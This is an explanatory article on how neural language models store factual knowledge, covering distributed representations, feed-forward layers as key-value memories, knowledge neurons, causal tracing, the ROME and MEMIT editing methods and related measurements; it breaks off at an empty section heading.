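# The unit of memory in a neural network: separate facts, concepts or distributed patterns

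## What counts as a memory in a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs fit the training data. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", it will very likely continue with "Paris". No programmer entered that answer. Training produced it, along with everything else the model can do, by adjusting the same set of weights, and no index shows which ones are responsible for it.

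Researchers broadly agree that a neural network's weights hold its knowledge, but they don't agree on what counts as a single memory. It could be a separate fact, like an entry in a table. It could be a concept, with facts arising from the connections between concepts. Or it could be a pattern spread over a large part of the network, whose units also serve many other memories.

### One sentence, three descriptions

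Taken as a fact, the example has a subject (Eiffel Tower), a relation (is located in) and an object (Paris). *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) writes facts in this form and counts "is situated in" as a paraphrase of "is located in". The fact is therefore more abstract than any one sentence. The prompt "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" can be used to test for the same fact.

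A concept is something a network can represent in many contexts, such as a person, a place or a property. The example sentence involves the tower, Paris and, although it doesn't mention this, being a landmark. Each concept also comes up in other sentences, such as Paris in ones about the Seine or fashion, and being a landmark in ones about the Colosseum. Unlike a fact, a concept cannot be true or false, so there is nothing to correct in "Paris" alone. If concepts are the units of memory, the network may contain no item for the sentence as a whole, only a connection from the tower to Paris.

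The example can also be described as a long list of numbers. While the network processes the sentence, thousands of its units take on particular values. The same units take on other values for the Louvre or the boiling point of water. A distributed pattern is a state of many units, each of which takes part in many memories. This definition follows *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986).

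All three descriptions can be true of the same network, since a distributed pattern may represent a concept and a fact may link two concepts. The dispute is over which description identifies parts that one can find, change or remove separately.

In this literature, "pattern" can mean a state of the network, as in "distributed pattern", or a regularity in text, such as phrases that end in the same word. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, uses the second sense when it cites work that ties parts of a network to "human-interpretable textual patterns".

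### How a transformer arrives at "Paris"

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from Hase and colleagues, "Space Needle" becomes "Space", "Need" and "le". The transformer then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, using a lookup table called the embedding.

From there on, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Its length runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language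 Models* (2024) gives the update that each layer makes, leaving out some technical details:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and $f_i^{l}$ is what the feed-forward part adds.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head takes part of the stream at the current or earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model predicts the next token from the stream at the last token, "in". The embedding of "in" contains nothing about towers, so the information that makes "Paris" likely must come from earlier positions, and only attention can move it.

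The feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each with an input vector and an output vector. The network compares the stream with the input vector and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to get the neuron's activation. It then scales the output vector by that activation and adds it to the stream. The input vector resembles a key and the output vector resembles the value it fetches, and the view that these layers store separate facts starts from this resemblance. The layers are large enough to be a candidate, since they contain about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

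After the last layer, another matrix, called the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the model works correctly, "Paris" has the highest score.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that touch it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate of the stream is therefore an arbitrary choice of unit, so researchers look for directions in the stream instead. Neurons are less arbitrary because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so a rotation would change the result. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the earlier neurons outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one. The stream may therefore have to carry more features than it has dimensions, which researchers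 call superposition.

### Weights and activations

Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations, the values that units take for a particular input, change from one input to the next. A model in the middle of a cake recipe still has, in its weights, whatever will later produce "Paris", but its activations may have nothing to do with Paris. Hinton and colleagues wrote of distributed memories in general that patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere", and that the network can re-create them because training has set the connection strengths suitably.

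Jia and colleagues report a similar division, in which the parameters are long-term memory, while the hidden states and the cache of attention results for earlier tokens are short-term memory. They put documents that a model retrieves from outside, and the records that AI agents keep of their own work, under separate headings. If the prompt includes the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a correct answer about its location is not evidence that the weights store that fact.

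The distinction between weights and activations is easy to lose in practice, because many of the tools measure activations while the conclusions are about weights. If the residual stream at layer 16 clearly carries "Paris", the weights that put it there could be in any earlier layer, or in several.

### Localist and distributed representation

In a localist representation, one unit stands for one thing, whereas in a distributed representation, many units together stand for each thing and each unit helps represent many things. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) uses coloured shapes to compare such schemes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. The table below compares them using four landmarks, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

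| Item | One unit per landmark | One unit per property (Paris, London, tower, museum) | Shared units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| Louvre | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| Big Ben | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 |
| British Museum | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

With one unit per landmark, silencing the first unit erases the Eiffel Tower and leaves the other landmarks intact. Three units are enough for four landmarks if the landmarks share them, but the effect of damage is then much harder to predict. The first shared unit is active for the Eiffel Tower, but silencing it still leaves the Eiffel Tower with a unique code (0 1 0). It also makes Big Ben and the British Museum indistinguishable, because both now have the code 0 1 1, even though the unit was already silent for Big Ben.

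The middle scheme is distributed if the items are landmarks, since each landmark needs two units, but localist if the items are properties. So whether a scheme is localist or distributed depends on what we count as the items. Olah argues that people use "distributed" both for composing independent properties and for packing many unrelated items into few units, and that these are competing strategies. Composition makes it easy to generalise, because anything the network learns about the "Paris" unit also applies to the Louvre. Packing saves units, but a simple read-out can no longer pick out most properties.

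A distributed pattern can also be confined to one part of a network. Hinton and colleagues expected a network to have separate modules for very different kinds of content, with distributed patterns inside each module. Evidence that a fact depends on a few middle layers is therefore compatible with the fact being stored as a distributed pattern within those layers.

### Four tests of storage

The claim that a particular place in a network stores a fact can mean at least four things, and each has its own test.

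One test is whether the fact can be read out at that place. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover "Paris" from the activations there, or they apply the unembedding to the stream halfway through the network and see which tokens score highest. The result depends on the decoder. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity even though a simple decoder can recover it only after further processing. A decoder that had learned enough geography could get "Paris" from the embedding of "Eiffel Tower", before the model has recalled anything. Researchers therefore prefer simple, linear probes, but these can mislead too. In the first scheme of the table, the sum of the first two units detects Paris perfectly, although no single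 unit stands for Paris.

In the dependence test, researchers intervene on the model. In ablation, they switch a component off and measure what the model loses. In causal tracing, they run the prompt unchanged, then run it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, which makes the right answer unlikely. They then restore internal states from the clean run to see which ones bring the answer back. For a prompt about the Space Needle, Hase and colleagues report a probability for "Seattle" of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noisy one, a large enough gap to measure recovery.

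Model editing is a different kind of intervention because it alters weights. A researcher changes the weights in one place so that the model answers "Rome", then checks for side effects. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual requirements: the new answer should hold when the question is rephrased, other facts should stay the same, the edit should change few parameters, and the model's general quality should not suffer.

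The most demanding test is exclusivity, meaning that the place holds this fact and nothing else. Only something close to the first scheme in the table would pass. The test is also the hardest to carry out, because a researcher can check only a sample of other facts and abilities. *Moir* (2026), a paper on an editing method, used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, but warns that the weights in those layers "do not store facts in isolation", so changing one fact can damage unrelated abilities.

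### Why one test does not stand in for another

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. Baker and colleagues treat carrying information, having it in a usable format and using it as separate properties of an internal state. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar proposal by Harding, in which a network represents a property only if its activations carry information about the property and the network uses that information for the task. Benz and colleagues found a case in GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. For a prompt about the Space Needle ending "is located in downtown", the token "Seattle" was among the ten highest-scoring at layer 3, while causal tracing pointed to layer 18. The early "Seattle" disappeared when they reworded the prompt so that it no longer ended in "downtown". The early result probably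 reflected an association between the two words and had little to do with the Space Needle.

A prediction can depend on a part of the network that doesn't store the fact. The prediction of "Paris" depends on the embedding of "Eiffel" and on any attention head that carries the result to the last position, but a head that relays an answer need not be where the answer comes from. The reverse error is also possible. If the network has a second route to "Paris", switching off the first may change nothing. The wording of the prompt can also affect the result. With three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower fact, Benz and colleagues got three locations from causal tracing, at layers 16, 12 and 20, and a spread of eight layers is large for a fact that is supposed to be stored in one place. The locations did tend to fall in a similar region of the model, and Benz and colleagues call for more thorough study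 before anyone draws firm conclusions.

A successful edit also doesn't show that the old fact was at the edited place. For 652 facts that the model GPT-J completes correctly, Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit at that layer worked. This may be because everything a layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, so an edit at any of many layers can add a new signal strong enough to outweigh the old one. One of the case studies by Benz and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. In the unedited GPT2-XL, the first sign of "South Africa" as Elon Musk's birthplace appeared among the top tokens at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17 that changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old entry, the new answer would probably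 have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. This single example shows how an edit can change the answer without revealing how the model held the original fact.

Even if a neuron stored only one fact, a probe on its activation would not always detect that fact. A neuron reserved for the Eiffel Tower's location would be inactive while the network processed a cake recipe, so the probe would find nothing, even though the fact was still stored in the neuron's weights.

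### What depends on the choice of unit

Anyone who wants to correct, remove or audit a model's knowledge has to assume something about the units in which it is stored. If the model stores facts separately, correcting one means rewriting its entry and finding every related entry that should also change. If it stores concepts and the links between them, a good correction should carry over to related questions automatically, but changing a concept also affects every other fact that uses it. If all the knowledge shares the same weights, each correction slightly disturbs something else, and a thousand corrections may add up to real damage. Removal requires more than correction. A model edited to give a wrong home address for a private person passes the editing test, but the true address may still come out under another phrasing or in a probe. Certifying that a model lacks some piece of dangerous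 knowledge is hardest, because an auditor who finds nothing may have looked only at the wrong kind of unit.

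## The view that feed-forward layers store separate facts

If a network stores facts as separate entries, a researcher should be able to find the entry for the Eiffel Tower's location and change it to Madrid without changing where the network places the Louvre. Researchers have come fairly close to doing this. The case for separate entries starts from the structure of the feed-forward layer, and its best evidence comes from experiments that rewrite facts in the weights.

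### The layer as a lookup table

Let $x$ be the vector that enters a feed-forward layer at one token position, $k_i$ the input vector of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ its output vector. Leaving out constant terms, the output of a layer with $n$ neurons is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is the neuron's activation, and a common choice of $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If an input matched just one key, the layer would return that neuron's value vector, scaled by the activation, much as a table returns the entry for a search term.

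In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compared this formula with that of a neural memory, an earlier kind of network with an explicit list of keys and values. The two formulas are the same except that a neural memory rescales its matches to add up to one. This interpretation is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same sum.

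The formula holds for any layer of this form, though, even one with random weights. It describes where a network could store entries, but it doesn't show that those entries contain facts.

### What triggers a key

To find out what the entries contain, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. Each layer had 4,096 neurons with one key each, for a total of 65,536 keys, and they sampled ten keys per layer. For each sampled key, they ran the training sentences through the model, cutting each sentence off after every word, and kept the 25 fragments that activated the neuron most. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 fragments.

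The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, up to about the ninth, most patterns were superficial, such as a key in layer 1 that responded to fragments ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, the fragments tended to share a topic and often had no words in common, as with a key in layer 16 that responded to text about television shows. Deleting the last word of a fragment also changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which fits the students' labels.

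The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to each value vector and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the key's strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate of agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, thousands of times the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. Some values matched their keys' triggers much more closely. For one neuron in layer 15, the value's top token was "part", and "part" was the next word in 92 per cent of the key's 50 strongest triggers, such as a phrase beginning "owing in large".

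These can be called entries, but they hold habits of language rather than facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They also usually worked in combination. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was often a very common word such as "the", or the input was only a few words long. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may act as a cache for very common patterns, while other patterns require a combination of neurons.

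### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) started from facts and looked for the neurons responsible for them. They used a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT is a language model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. A typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is ___."

Their method, integrated gradients, scores each neuron by how much it contributes to the right answer. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron's activation is set to $w$, and let $\bar{w}$ be the activation it normally has on this prompt. The score is

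$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\, d\alpha$$

The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron's activation rises gradually from zero to its normal value. If nothing else changes, it equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the drop in probability if that neuron alone were silent. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

A neuron can score highly on one prompt because it helps with the grammar. "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" therefore kept only neurons that scored well on most of a fact's differently worded prompts, of which there were about nine on average. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts. That number is partly the researchers' choice, because they adjusted the filter for each relation until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same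 relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared only 0.09.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. When Dai and colleagues picked neurons only for being highly active, the same operations changed the probability by less than 2 per cent. A fact's neurons also seemed to respond to the fact itself, not only to its words. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland were most active on web sentences that stated it, and least active on sentences that named both places without stating it.

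They also tried to change the model's answers by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the value vectors of the selected neurons and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34 per cent of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. In another test, they zeroed the 20 neurons selected most often for a given relation. Doing this for place of birth roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on that relation and raised it by only 1.1 per cent on others.

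So a handful of neurons out of nearly 37,000 can strongly and fairly selectively affect a model's recall of a fact. But a 29 per cent fall would only lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35, so most of the support for the right answer comes from elsewhere. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for such neurons to models that process both images and text. Other researchers have disputed that these neurons store facts at all.

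### Causal tracing in three runs

Dai and colleagues examined only the position of the blank, where BERT produces its answer, and most of the neurons they identified were in the top layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every position and layer of GPT-2 XL, which reads only from left to right. They used causal tracing, with a clean, a corrupted and a restored run for each fact.

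Across 1,000 facts that the model completes correctly, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run, which adds noise to the subject's tokens. The noise needs a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, or the fall in probability is too small to be useful.

The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal state, at one position and layer. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

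$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{answer})$$

Repeating this for each state gives a map of where the information needed for the answer passes through the network.

States in the last layers at the end of the prompt had large effects, as expected, since the model takes its prediction from there. A group of much earlier states, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, also had large effects, which was surprising. Restoring the stream after layer 15 at that token recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the 18.6 points that the noise had removed. At this early site, feed-forward outputs had a larger peak effect than attention outputs (6.6 points versus 1.6).

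To test what the feed-forward layers do there, Meng and colleagues restored a state as before, but froze the feed-forward outputs at the same position at their corrupted values, so that these layers could not respond to the restored information. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention made no comparable difference. It appears that the low layers carry something like the subject's identity, and that the middle feed-forward layers turn this into what the model needs for the answer.

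From these results they proposed that the middle feed-forward layers receive a representation of the subject at its last token and add properties of that subject to the stream. Attention in the higher layers would then copy the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They found similar maps in other models, including GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters. There were exceptions, though most made sense. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

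The 6.6 points come from restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward layers together. Restoring only one layer's output had almost no effect, which fits less well with the idea of a single entry. Meng and colleagues concluded that the information builds up across layers. They still conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact, and tested this by writing a fact into one.

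### Deriving the ROME edit

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, the matrix $W$ that contains the neurons' output vectors. ROME treats the whole input to $W$, the list of all the neurons' activations, as the key. Geva and colleagues interpret each neuron as having its own key, whereas a key in ROME is a pattern across the layer's neurons, so an entry need not correspond to any one neuron.

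A matrix can store many pairs of this kind at once, provided that $W k_j \approx v_j$ for every stored key $k_j$ and its value $v_j$. Such a matrix is called a linear associative memory, an idea that goes back to work by Kohonen and by Anderson in 1972. Put the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$. ROME assumes that training has made the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$ as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

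$$W C = V K^{T}, \qquad C = K K^{T}$$

Now suppose that an editor wants the key $k_*$, which stands for the Eiffel Tower, to produce a new value $v_*$, which leads to "Madrid". The old pairs should suffer as little as possible. That is a least-squares problem with a constraint:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The standard approach is to add a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, with one number for each component of the constraint. The function to work with is then

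$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^{T}(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero gives $\hat{W}C = VK^{T} + \Lambda k_*^{T}$. Subtracting the equation for the old matrix leaves

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{T}$$

If $C$ has an inverse, multiplying by it gives the update. Applying the new matrix to $k_*$ and requiring the result to be $v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$:

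$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The added term is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. Such a matrix has rank one, hence the name. The column is the desired change in the output, up to a scaling factor, and the row determines which inputs receive that change.

Three quantities in the formula have to come from the model. Nobody has a list of the keys stored in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the activations for 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, up to a constant factor that cancels out. For $k_*$, they put random text in front of the subject's name and averaged the activations at the name's last token. They found $v_*$ by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output until the model favoured the new answer. A penalty discouraged changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the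 model would place the tower in Madrid but still describe it as a tower. The weights change only in the final update, after $v_*$ has been found.

### What happens to the other entries

The same formula shows what an edit does to any other stored key $k$. Its output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

The fraction is the share of the edit that spills over. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length one, the fraction is the dot product $k_* \cdot k$. The table shows an invented example in which each key has three numbers and each output has two, a score for Paris and a score for Madrid. The edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Madrid.

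| Stored item | Key | Dot product with edited key | Output before (Paris, Madrid) | Output after (Paris, Madrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Louvre | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Boiling point of water | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The edit changes the Eiffel Tower's output by (−1, 1). The Louvre's key has a dot product of 0.6 with the edited key, so the Louvre's output changes by 60 per cent of that, and Madrid now scores higher than Paris. The key for the boiling point of water is orthogonal to the edited key, so its output doesn't change. In this example, the edit also changes the answer to Madrid for any Paris landmark whose key has a dot product above 0.5 with the edited key.

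Separate storage therefore requires nearly orthogonal keys, at least for items that should be able to change independently. Even small overlaps can add up over many edits. If a hundred edits each overlap with a stored key by 0.05 and all push its output in the same direction, they would move that output by five times the size of one edit.

Real layers have some protection that the example leaves out. If most keys share a large common component, $C^{-1}$ gives that component little weight, so editing the output for one key can barely change the output for another even when their dot product is high. ROME makes the total disturbance over the sampled text as small as the constraint allows, but it doesn't guarantee a small disturbance for any particular neighbour.

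Facts about the same subject are a harder case. ROME computes the key from the subject alone, so the Eiffel Tower's height has nearly the same key as its location, and editing the location changes the layer's output for the height almost as much. The model can still recall the height only if later layers read it from a part of the output that the edit doesn't change. The thing ROME rewrites therefore seems more like a record of one subject's properties than an entry for a single fact.

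### How well single edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested their edits with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they built. Each statement comes with rephrased prompts and with prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose correct answers should not change. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's stated location, the neighbours might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, as in the table above. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and tested each one separately.

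After a ROME edit, the model ranked the new answer above the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when the question was reworded. For the neighbours, the true answer ranked above the false one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was just as good at producing the new answer, but the neighbours' score fell to 40.4 per cent. Editing through knowledge neurons barely worked in this test, with the new answer ranked above the old one in 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent without any edit.

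The neighbours' score is the best support so far for separate entries. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours that ought to have similar keys, and a single edit rarely changed whether the right answer ranked above the false one. But the score measures only that ranking, so it misses smaller shifts. The right answer's average lead fell from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points, which suggests that some of the edit's effect reaches the neighbours.

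The edits also affected what the model wrote when it wasn't asked about the fact directly. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. It described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. After an edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed it near Loch Lomond. The model evidently combined the new location with other things it could already produce about Scotland, since a superficial change of wording would not explain the mention of Loch Lomond.

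Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found its peak. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there, but when Hase and colleagues later compared individual facts, they found almost no relation between tracing results and edit success. ROME's derivation applies to any matrix, so it can't show whether a particular matrix stores the facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

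### Writing thousands of facts at once

If feed-forward layers store facts separately, a method that can edit one fact should be able to edit many. Applying ROME repeatedly to GPT-J worked well for up to ten facts, but performance deteriorated from about 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which calculates the edits together and spreads each one over several layers.

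The calculation for one layer starts from the same picture of an associative memory. Put the keys for the new facts in a matrix $K_1$ and the values they should have in $M_1$. MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old and new pairs together. The solution is to add

$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0 K_1$$

to the existing matrix $W_0$. Here $R$ contains the distance between the current and the desired output for each new fact, and $C_0$ again summarises the old keys, estimated from a sample of text and multiplied by a number that sets how much the old memories count.

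ROME requires the layer to output the new fact exactly, while MEMIT balances fitting the new fact against preserving the old ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two methods. With a single new key of length one and $C_0$ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT's formula moves the output only halfway to its target. The output for a stored key whose dot product with the new one is 0.6 then moves by 30 per cent of the intended change, instead of 60 per cent under ROME, so MEMIT disturbs neighbouring facts less but makes the edit less complete.

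Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. For each fact, they searched for a change to the stream after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. They then edited the layers in order, starting with layer 3. They aimed for layer 3 to supply one-sixth of the required change, layer 4 one-fifth of what remained, and so on up to layer 8, which was to supply the rest. They reran the model after editing each layer, because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

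Their largest test inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements into one model. The table shows, as percentages, how often the model preferred the new answer, how often it still did after the prompt was rephrased, and how often it kept the right answer for neighbouring subjects.

| Model and method | New answer | New answer, rephrased | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edits | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
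| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| GPT-J, repeated ROME edits | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, no edits | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

After repeated ROME edits, the model did no better than chance on all three measures. The fine-tuned model scored high on the new answers but could no longer write normal text. MEMIT kept text quality close to the original model's. It lowered the score on the neighbours by about ten percentage points, which is small for 10,000 changes to six matrices. However, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that damage builds up when edits are made one after another.

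The team also edited facts from two different relations together, up to 700 at a time. This worked about as well as the average of editing each relation separately, so the edits barely interfered with each other. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and the sport that an athlete plays was hard to change with every method.

MEMIT strengthens the practical case for this view because it can change thousands of facts almost independently. However, it spreads each new fact over six layers, and over many neurons in each layer. This weakens the simple picture of a table, since facts may be separable without each having its own location.

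### Specialization in newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2018 and 2022. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 openly available models, including several generations of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, and found that the better ones store knowledge of different topics more separately.

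They chose 525 subjects with their own Wikipedia articles, such as people, places and events, and had GPT-4o write ten multiple-choice questions about each. For a given subject, they compared each neuron's average activation on those ten questions with its average on 50 questions about other subjects. They then silenced the neurons with the largest differences in every layer except the first five. If the neurons are specialized, accuracy should fall on the chosen subject and hold up elsewhere. The parameter specialization score measures the gap:

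$$\mathrm{PSS} = \frac{|A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{subject}}|}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{other}}$ and $A_{\text{subject}}$ are the accuracies after silencing, and $A_{\text{before}}$ is the overall accuracy before it. If a model's accuracy drops from 80 per cent to 70 on other subjects and to 54 on the chosen one, the score is 0.2. The published scores are averages over five settings, which silence between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons.

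Across the 20 models, the score correlated with accuracy on the questions (0.92). It also rose with model size, from 0.019 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 0.184 for the one with 14 billion parameters, and it was higher for subjects with more Wikipedia page views. In snapshots from the training of OLMo 2, it stayed below 0.1 until after step 510,000 and then climbed. Some of the correlation with accuracy may come from the measure itself, because a model that can't answer questions about a subject has little accuracy to lose, and dividing by the earlier accuracy may not fully correct for that.

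Hong and colleagues therefore ran a training experiment to look for a causal link. They collected web pages about ten well-known subjects and continued training LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B on them. In one version, training could change all the neurons' output vectors. In another, it could change only those of a small set of neurons, the ones most active for the subject. For comparison, they also trained a random set of the same size and, separately, everything except the most active set.

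Training only the most active neurons gave the best results, raising accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67 for LLaMA2 and from 0.72 to 0.77 for Qwen2. Training all the output vectors raised it to 0.63 and 0.73, and training the random set made both models slightly worse. Measures of made-up content in the answers also improved most when only the most active neurons were trained. With only ten subjects and reported spreads of 0.1 to 0.3 on the accuracies, these gains could easily be smaller or larger in a repeat. The specialization scores are harder to use, because LLaMA2's score before the extra training was 0.67, several times that of Qwen2, although Qwen2 is more accurate. This doesn't fit the pattern across the 20 models.

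If the result holds, new knowledge about a subject is more useful to a model when it goes into neurons that already respond to that subject. This is good evidence that it matters where in a layer knowledge goes. But the unit is everything the model can answer about a subject, such as Barack Obama, and the gap between subjects was widest when roughly a fifth of the neurons were silent. These groups of neurons are large and overlap, unlike a store with one entry per fact.

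## The view that concepts are directions shared among neurons

Different subjects activate overlapping groups of neurons, so the single neuron may be the wrong unit to look for. Another view is that the units are concepts, each of which is a direction in the space of activations. Most of these directions involve many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many directions. The best evidence comes from methods that recover such directions from a trained model, and from experiments in which changing a direction's strength produces a matching change in the output.

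### Concepts as directions

A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a fixed direction in that space, and the activations are a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present:

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Here $W_1$ is the direction for the first concept and $x_1$ is how strongly that concept is present. For the words "Eiffel Tower", the sum might contain a lot of the "landmark" and "Paris" directions and none of the "boiling point" direction.

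Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite a well-known result about word embeddings as evidence that concepts are directions. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. They also expect networks to represent concepts this way because a neuron multiplies its input by fixed weights, so it can pick out a concept stored as a direction in one step. Most other formats would take several layers to decode.

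Researchers call such a direction a feature, but the word has no settled definition. If any function of the input counted, "cat plus car" would be a feature. If features had to be understandable to people, the definition would exclude cases such as a chemical structure that a model represented before chemists knew of it. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron. Representing some concepts may require a curve rather than a single direction.

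### Room for more concepts than dimensions

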